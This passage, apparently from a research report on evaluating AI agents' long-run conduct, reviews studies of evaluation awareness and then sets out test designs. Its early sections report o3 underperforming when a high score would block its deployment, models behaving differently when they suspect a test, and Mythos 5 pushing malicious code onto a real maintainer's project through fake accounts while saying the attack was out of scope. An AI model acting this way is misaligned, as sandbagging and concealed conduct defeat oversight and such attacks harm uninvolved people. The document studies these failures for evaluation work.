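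Researchers have also altered models' awareness of being tested. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn described experiments that edited a model's written reasoning. Removing remarks about being tested increased covert misconduct, and inserting such remarks from another run reduced it. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes a similar result from an Anthropic report on one of its models, in which suppressing an internal pattern linked to this awareness moderately increased misaligned behavior. These experiments are good evidence that noticing a test can cause better conduct. Even an agent that gave the future no weight could behave this way, if it had learned to follow rules mainly in situations that resemble tests.

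There is less evidence about consequences. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) of OpenAI, in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, studied the training of o3, a 2025 OpenAI model. During part of o3's capabilities training, before any safety training, the model went from writing that it might be in an alignment test in 2% of such tests to doing so in 20.6%. Its misconduct did not generally fall. In one scenario, its reasoning about oversight became more elaborate, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it started.

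Another of their scenarios varied the consequence of the test score. In one version, the model learned that scoring above a certain threshold would prevent its deployment. In a control version, scoring below the threshold would prevent it. The model's awareness of the test rose significantly during training only in the first version, which gave it a reason to score badly. In that version, the share of runs with misaligned actions rose from 1.7% late in the capabilities training to 10.8% in the released model. Schoen and Nitishinskaya judge that the consequences for its deployment or capabilities at least partly motivated the released model's misconduct.

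This resembles the waiting condition, because the model gives up a good result now for a better position later. But the scenario included the link between score and deployment, and in most runs the model did not act on it. The experiment is evidence that a model can respond to a test's later consequences when it learns about them, but it does not establish that the model works out such consequences by itself or holds one goal across many tasks.

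A fall in written remarks about tests is also hard to interpret. In a scenario about falsifying records, reasoning about oversight or rewards fell from 54.9% of runs to 2.7% between late capabilities training and release, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to act well for good reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight. Schoen and Nitishinskaya were still working on ways to distinguish these explanations.

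### Replays of an attack on a real software project

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and some safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the intended scope that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most severe case, it submitted malicious code to an uninvolved person's software project and created fake accounts to pressure that person into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

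The model had described the project's maintainer as a simulated character. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation without internet access to test whether better information would have stopped the model. They took a summary of the model's work from just before the attack, added up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was real and unrelated to the test, and let the model continue.

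The clarifications did not lower the attack rate. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in each of 25 runs. Yet when the researchers questioned it separately, with about four clarifications it answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Adding an explicit instruction not to attack reduced attacks to 3 in 25 runs.

Five of the six other models in the main comparison also showed a gap between their answers and their actions. They often continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. The size of the gap depended on the question, and only three of the seven models showed a clear gap when the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real. With either question, an evaluator who only interviewed Mythos 5 would have formed a much better opinion of it than one who watched it work.

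Mythos 5 did not behave like a patient agent investing in its future. An agent with plans beyond the test would have had good reason to hold back, because its developer might restrict it for attacking a real person. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favored conclusions that let the model complete its task, though they had little direct evidence about its training. In the replays with all 16 clarifications, the model became more likely as the task went on to say that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence did not support this claim.

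The institute then tested eight models in 100 other simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32% and Claude Opus 5 in 1%. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did, possibly for different reasons. When GPT-5.5 stopped short of an attack, its reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles, while Opus 5.5's was mostly that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5 might therefore behave worse where attacking is easier.

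Newer Claude models attacked less but also wrote more often that they might be in an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. The institute could not determine whether the newer models attacked less because of better training or greater awareness of tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about this.

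Awareness of being tested can also distort results in the opposite direction. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tools' results were fabricated. If it concluded that no real person was at risk, its attack rate may overstate what it would do on a real network. But a model's belief that its surroundings are simulated does not excuse an attack, because the belief may be wrong, as the July incident showed.

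Opus 5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code in 300 runs. If these runs were independent, they would rule out a rate above about 1% in tests like these, but not a higher rate in situations the model does not take for a test. They also don't show whether Opus 5.5 plans for what follows a test. To find out, researchers would need to keep a test equally recognizable and change only what its result leads to, as Schoen and Nitishinskaya did with the deployment threshold.

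## How to design tests that say more about long-run conduct

Evaluators can vary a test's length, ending and starting state, as well as the consequences of its result. If some of the agent's moves change when they vary one of these, they know those moves depend on the test.

### Announcing several lengths

In a *length sweep*, evaluators give fresh copies of an agent the same task with different announced lengths and compare the first moves. Suppose the warehouse agent starts in its steady state and leftover pallets have no value. A good planner first orders nothing if the announced length is three weeks or less, and two pallets if it is four weeks or more. Evaluators need only the first order from each run, so testing an announced length of two years takes no longer than testing one of two weeks. But ending the run early makes the announcement false, and agents that learn of the practice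 may stop believing such announcements.

If an agent's first move stops changing as the test gets longer, that is evidence of its long-run policy, but not proof. Suppose a second supplier charges $620 a pallet instead of $600, and at the end of week 52 pays $5,000 to a firm that has bought every pallet from it. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the extra cost of a year's purchases is worth about $1,630 today and the rebate about $2,995, so an agent with no end date should choose the more expensive supplier. In a truncated test of 51 weeks or fewer, the rebate never arrives, so the agent chooses the cheaper one. Evaluators who announced tests of 4, 8, 13, 26 and 51 weeks would see the same choice each time, but a 52-week test would reverse it.

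*Predicting Long Term Sequential Policy Value Using Softer Surrogates* (Nam, Nie et al., 2024) describes the extreme case, in which two policies pass through the same states until the last step, where one earns 100 and the other nothing. Only a full-length observation can tell them apart. A truncated test cannot by itself rule out a later reward, so a plateau is most informative when evaluators know the longest delay between a move and its payoff and extend the sweep past it.

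The agent must also take the announced length into account, and language models differ in this. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models play ten-round games in which nobody can punish a player for defecting in the last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in round 1 and more than 54% of the time through round 9, but never in round 10. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in round 10, and GPT-5 Nano less than 3% of the time in every round. An evaluator who saw only the last round would group Gemini 3 Pro with GPT-5 Nano, although Gemini 3 Pro cooperated far more often in the earlier rounds.

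GPT-5 Nano may have reasoned backwards from the known end, or it may defect however long the game is. The larger GPT-5 did reason backwards in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), concluding that a known end after ten periods made attacking at least as good as holding back in every period. A test with no fixed end might separate the two explanations, but varying the game's length can't, because backward reasoning leads to defection at every finite length.

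Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, compared games with a fixed end to games with a stated chance of continuing. In each round, models from the Qwen 2.5 family divided 20 tokens between themselves and a shared pot. The instruction-tuned model with 32 billion parameters contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end, while smaller models contributed about the same in both versions. But even the large model usually kept up its contribution in a known final round. A model like this could produce a perfect plateau in a length sweep because its choices don't depend on how many rounds remain. Evaluators should therefore also check the last moves in a task where a good planner would change them, since stable first moves are stronger evidence about long-run conduct if the last moves respond to the end.

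Omitting the number of rounds from the prompt does not make a test equivalent to a game with no end. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) reports that when the prompt gave no number of rounds, agents acted as if they were randomly mixing short-sighted and long-term play, and their behavior depended heavily on the model. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects a related mistake in its first version, which scored models against the solution for players who know when the game ends. The games lasted 15 rounds, but the prompt gave only the number of the current round.

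### Stopping at random

Evaluators can remove the foreseeable end by letting chance decide when the test stops. Suppose that after each step it continues with probability $q$. The agent collects the reward $r_t$ only if the test has survived $t-1$ draws, which has probability $q^{t-1}$. Its expected discounted total is therefore

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} q^{t-1}\gamma^{t-1}r_t=\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}(q\gamma)^{t-1}r_t.$$

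This is the objective of an agent with no end date and a discount factor of $q\gamma$. The agent can't foresee which week will be the last, so it has no reason to run down its stock for the end. But it is less patient than it would be in deployment. With $\gamma = 0.999$ and a 1% chance of stopping at each step, it acts as if $\gamma$ were about 0.989. It would wait at most 208 steps for a reward ten times as large as an immediate one, compared with 2,301 in deployment.

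This matters more when payoffs come later. The warehouse agent, with $\gamma = 0.99$ a week, keeps restocking unless the stopping chance exceeds about 15% a week. But its choice of supplier changes above about 2%, because the rebate is no longer worth waiting for. To see the long-run choice, evaluators would have to run a test that lasts at least 50 weeks on average, or else announce the stopping chance and record only the first order. In general, if the agent's discounting is equivalent to an average lifespan of $M$ steps and the test lasts $L$ steps on average, the agent plans as if its lifespan were about $LM/(L+M)$, which is always shorter than $L$.

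Economists have used random stopping since the 1970s to imitate endless games in the laboratory. *Infinitely repeated games in the laboratory* (Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) compares the standard method with three others that separate the expected number of rounds from the discount factor. In one of them, players learn only at the end of a block of rounds whether the game has already ended. This gives the experimenter a longer record, and the players' incentives stay the same because a move matters only if the game was still going on.

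A guaranteed minimum length also produces a longer record, but it brings back a change the agent can foresee. The language-model games in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) had 200 guaranteed rounds and then a 75% chance of continuing after each round. By round 200, a player can expect only three more rounds. Under these rules, the warehouse agent would place its last order in week 198, because an order in week 199 would pay off only if the test reached week 202, which has a 56% chance.

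The equivalence with discounting also depends on which periods' rewards count. *Payment schemes in random-termination experimental games* notes that paying for every period preserves the equivalence only if players are risk-neutral, while paying only for the last period preserves it for any attitude to risk. Paying for one period drawn at random makes players favor the present, because period 1 is in the draw however short the game is. With a 10% chance of stopping after each period, period 2 then counts 61% as much as period 1, instead of the 90% that discounting implies.

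Finally, random stopping can reveal little about an agent's patience unless the agent responds to the stated chance of stopping. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran tournaments of a repeated cooperation game with stopping chances of 10%, 25% and 75%. With their payoffs, cooperating with a partner that never forgives a defection is worthwhile only if the chance of another round is at least 50%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash turned to defection as the expected length of the game fell, but OpenAI's GPT-4o mini stayed cooperative. Both models are now well behind the best.

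### Giving the final state a value

A truncated test encourages an agent to use up whatever has no value once the test ends. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated one-legged robot to travel as far as possible in a limited time. When the robot could observe the time left, it learned to throw itself forward at the end, a "photo finish" that would leave it on the ground if the simulation continued. They then trained robots whose objective included the estimated value of the state at the time limit. After training in episodes of 200 steps, one of these robots could hop for at least a million steps.

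Evaluators of the warehouse agent can work out the right values by hand. At the end of the test, pallets due to sell in the next three weeks are worth $1,000, $990 and $980 each, respectively, because no new order can arrive in time to replace them. A surplus pallet that arrives in the third week is worth only about $500, since it saves a $600 order but costs $98 to store. With a complete schedule of such values, the agent orders two pallets every week in a test of any length.

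Calculating this schedule requires solving the long-run problem first. When evaluators can't do that, they can run each test twice, scoring the final state too low in one run and too high in the other. In an eight-week warehouse test, scoring leftover pallets at $700 instead of zero changes only the last three orders. The first five orders are two pallets each in both runs, which suggests that they don't depend on how the test ends. But two scores can't cover every possible error. Neither includes the rebate due in week 52, so the agent would choose the cheaper supplier in both runs.

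The score must also change what the agent is trying to achieve. If evaluators count the leftover stock only after the test, without telling the agent, they measure its performance more fairly, but the agent still runs the stock down. Evaluators have to include the value of leftover stock in the agent's instructions or training, and check that the agent responds to it.

### Starting from saved states

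Evaluators can run late-start tests by running an agent for a long time once, saving its state at many points, and starting short tests from those saved states. Observing 20 decisions in week 26 would take 520 simulated weeks if each test started afresh, but 46 with one saved run.

The method assumes that the saved state contains everything that affects the agent's choice, including the stock and the agent's context and notes. Evaluators can check this by restarting the agent from many saved points and comparing its next moves with those in the original run. If the moves differ by more than the agent's ordinary randomness explains, the saved state leaves out something that affects the choice.

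An exact copy of a state from one run can still be unrepresentative. If the agent fell out with a good supplier in week 3, every later state from that run reflects the quarrel, so 20 restarts from those states only show how the agent responds to one history. Evaluators therefore need states from several runs. Pardo and colleagues make a similar point about training, where very diverse starting states can keep an agent from learning a policy that suits only a small part of the environment.

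Reusing an older model's saved runs to test a new model creates another problem. The new model would read a history of choices it might never have made, in a state it might never have reached. It could continue the old model's pattern, or recognize the history as artificial and behave as it does in tests. The UK AI Security Institute's replays of the Mythos 5 attack reduced this problem by starting from a summary of the model's own work. Histories that evaluators invent are the least reliable, because a capable model may notice inconsistencies among the many small details in, for example, four months of correspondence with suppliers.

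### Predicting the outcome from earlier runs

If evaluators have complete runs of other agents, they can learn how the start of a run relates to its outcome. *Short-Long Policy Evaluation with Novel Actions* (Nam, Chandak and Brunskill, 2024) introduced a version of this problem in which the new policy can take actions that don't appear in the old data. One of its methods, SLEV, fits a formula that predicts a run's total reward from its early states. The other, SLED, learns how states usually change, adjusts that model to the new policy's first steps and simulates the rest of the run.

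One test used the first five charging cycles of real batteries to predict whether each battery would last more than 550 cycles. SLEV was right 86.7% of the time and SLED 74.6%. When the training data contained only batteries that had lasted fewer than 700 cycles, SLEV's accuracy fell to 26.5%, worse than random guessing, while SLED's stayed the same.

In the later paper on softer surrogates, Nam and colleagues' central assumption is that the new and old policies have the same expected future reward after the same early history. They tested their method in a 200-step simulator of HIV treatment. After 20 steps, their best estimate had about an eighth of the error of extending the average early reward. After 50 steps, the most accurate method was to assume that the latest reward would continue, because most of the simulated patients had become stable. This shortcut suits a system that has already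 reached its turnpike. It did worse than their estimates in a simulator of sepsis treatment, where there is no reward until the patient recovers or dies.

*EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) predicts whether language-model agents will succeed before their runs finish. It used more than 21,000 completed runs from three benchmarks covering software repair, command-line work and tool use. After every step, one classifier estimates the probability of success and another the probability of failure, and the run stops when either estimate is high enough. In one 45-step run, the agent made the decisive one-line correction at step 23 and spent the remaining steps checking it.

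At the recommended settings, EarlyEval saved 13% to 26% of the steps and correctly predicted the outcome of 89% to 97% of the runs it stopped, all by agents it had not trained on. On the software benchmark, it stopped about 35% of runs and changed an agent's measured success rate by 1.1 percentage points on average. Failure was easier to predict than success because an agent that keeps making the same edit after the same error seldom recovers. The predictor was least accurate when the *scaffold*, the software that connects a model to its tools, was unfamiliar. With an unfamiliar scaffold on the command-line benchmark, only 69% of its predicted successes were correct, compared with 92% of its predicted failures.

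*Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) found similar limits with a predictor that needs only a few completed runs of each new task. It correctly judged 84% and 90% of the runs it stopped on two benchmarks, but did little better than chance on a third, which simulates medical diagnosis. It also worked for models it had not trained on, but on unfamiliar benchmarks it did no better than an untrained version.

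These tools predict whether an agent will complete a task, which is easier than predicting whether it will still follow its instructions in six months. An agent that buys honestly until it controls a larger budget violates the assumption of Nam and colleagues, because its early record matches an honest agent's but its later conduct does not. More data of the same kind will not help if no completed run contains such an agent. Shi and colleagues do not intend EarlyEval to replace full runs for published scores.

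### Why long runs are few and hard to read

Saved states and statistical predictors both require some complete long runs. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, explains why evaluators have so few of these runs and learn less from them than they could. Each run is so expensive that evaluators can repeat it only a few times, and experts don't have time to read hundreds of pages of transcript. A final score doesn't show abandoned strategies, recoveries or attempts to game the test. Performance also depends on the scaffold, so it can be hard to attribute a result to the model.

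Evaluators often have too few repetitions to conclude much about rare misconduct. If they see none in ten independent runs, they can say with 95% confidence only that it occurs in less than about 26% of runs.

The software package Transect helps people read transcripts by putting recorded events, token use and labels from a language model on one timeline, with links to the original text. Pilditch and colleagues tried it on a run in which a Claude Opus 4.7 agent wrote a machine-learning paper. It showed how the agent had worked, which a grade for the finished paper would not have revealed. The run produced almost 13 million tokens, 89% of them from work delegated to sub-agents. Reviewing and writing the manuscript took about three quarters of the tokens, while the labelling model classified only two of the main agent's 580 outputs as forming hypotheses.

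The labelling model classified each output five times and chose the same research activity every time for 82% of them, so its judgments are fairly stable, but they may still be wrong. Each output also received only one main label, so the count could miss hypotheses that the agent formed while doing something else. And a clearer view of one run cannot replace evidence from other runs. Evaluators could still use such a timeline to choose starting points for late-start tests. In this run, the system compressed the main agent's context eight times, and each compression might have removed an instruction.

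### A test plan for the stock-managing agent

Suppose the firm wants an agent to run the warehouse indefinitely, with a first review after two years. It tells the agent to maximize profit with a discount factor of 0.99 a week, and never to sign a contract for more than a year. Both suppliers are available, including the one with the rebate. Twenty complete two-year simulations would take 2,080 simulated weeks. The following plan takes 932:

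| Test | Set-up | What a good planner does | Simulated weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length sweep | Announced lengths of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 13, 51, 52 and 104 weeks, with 20 first orders at each | Orders nothing up to 3 weeks and two pallets from 4; chooses the dearer supplier from 52 | 180 |
| Random stopping | Stopping chances of 1% and 5% a week, with 20 first orders at each | Orders two pallets; chooses the dearer supplier at 1% and the cheaper one at 5% | 40 |
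| Opposite final scores | Eight-week tests with leftover pallets worth $0 or $700, ten of each | Makes the same first five orders, then orders none or ten | 160 |
| Long runs | Three two-year runs with no end date, saving the state every week | Orders two pallets a week; changes to the cheaper supplier after the rebate | 312 |
| Late starts | 20 one-week restarts from each of 12 saved states, each with an offer of a ten-year contract | Orders two pallets and refuses the contract | 240 |

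The evaluators should begin with the length sweep, because its result affects how they interpret the other tests. If the agent orders two pallets even when the announced length is one week, it is ignoring the announced end, and its steady orders reveal little about how far ahead it plans. Its choice of supplier is then more informative. If it always takes the cheaper one, they can raise the rebate to $50,000. The larger rebate may make the agent switch if it only discounts too heavily, but not if it never looks a year ahead.

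If the agent orders well at first but badly in the late starts, the evaluators can repeat the late starts with its notes removed. If the errors disappear, the notes probably caused them, and the firm can have the agent check or clear its notes regularly. If the errors remain, the evaluators should next check the rest of the saved context.

If the agent refuses all 240 contract offers and the restarts are independent, the evaluators can rule out a signing rate above about 1.2%. But the 12 states come from only three runs, so the true upper limit is higher, and an agent that recognizes the offer as a test may refuse it for that reason. The firm can guard against a mistake here with little effort by requiring a human signature on any contract longer than a year.

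Once the agent is at work, the firm can also save states from the real warehouse. Before each change of model, it can rerun the late-start tests from those states, using real correspondence instead of simulated letters.
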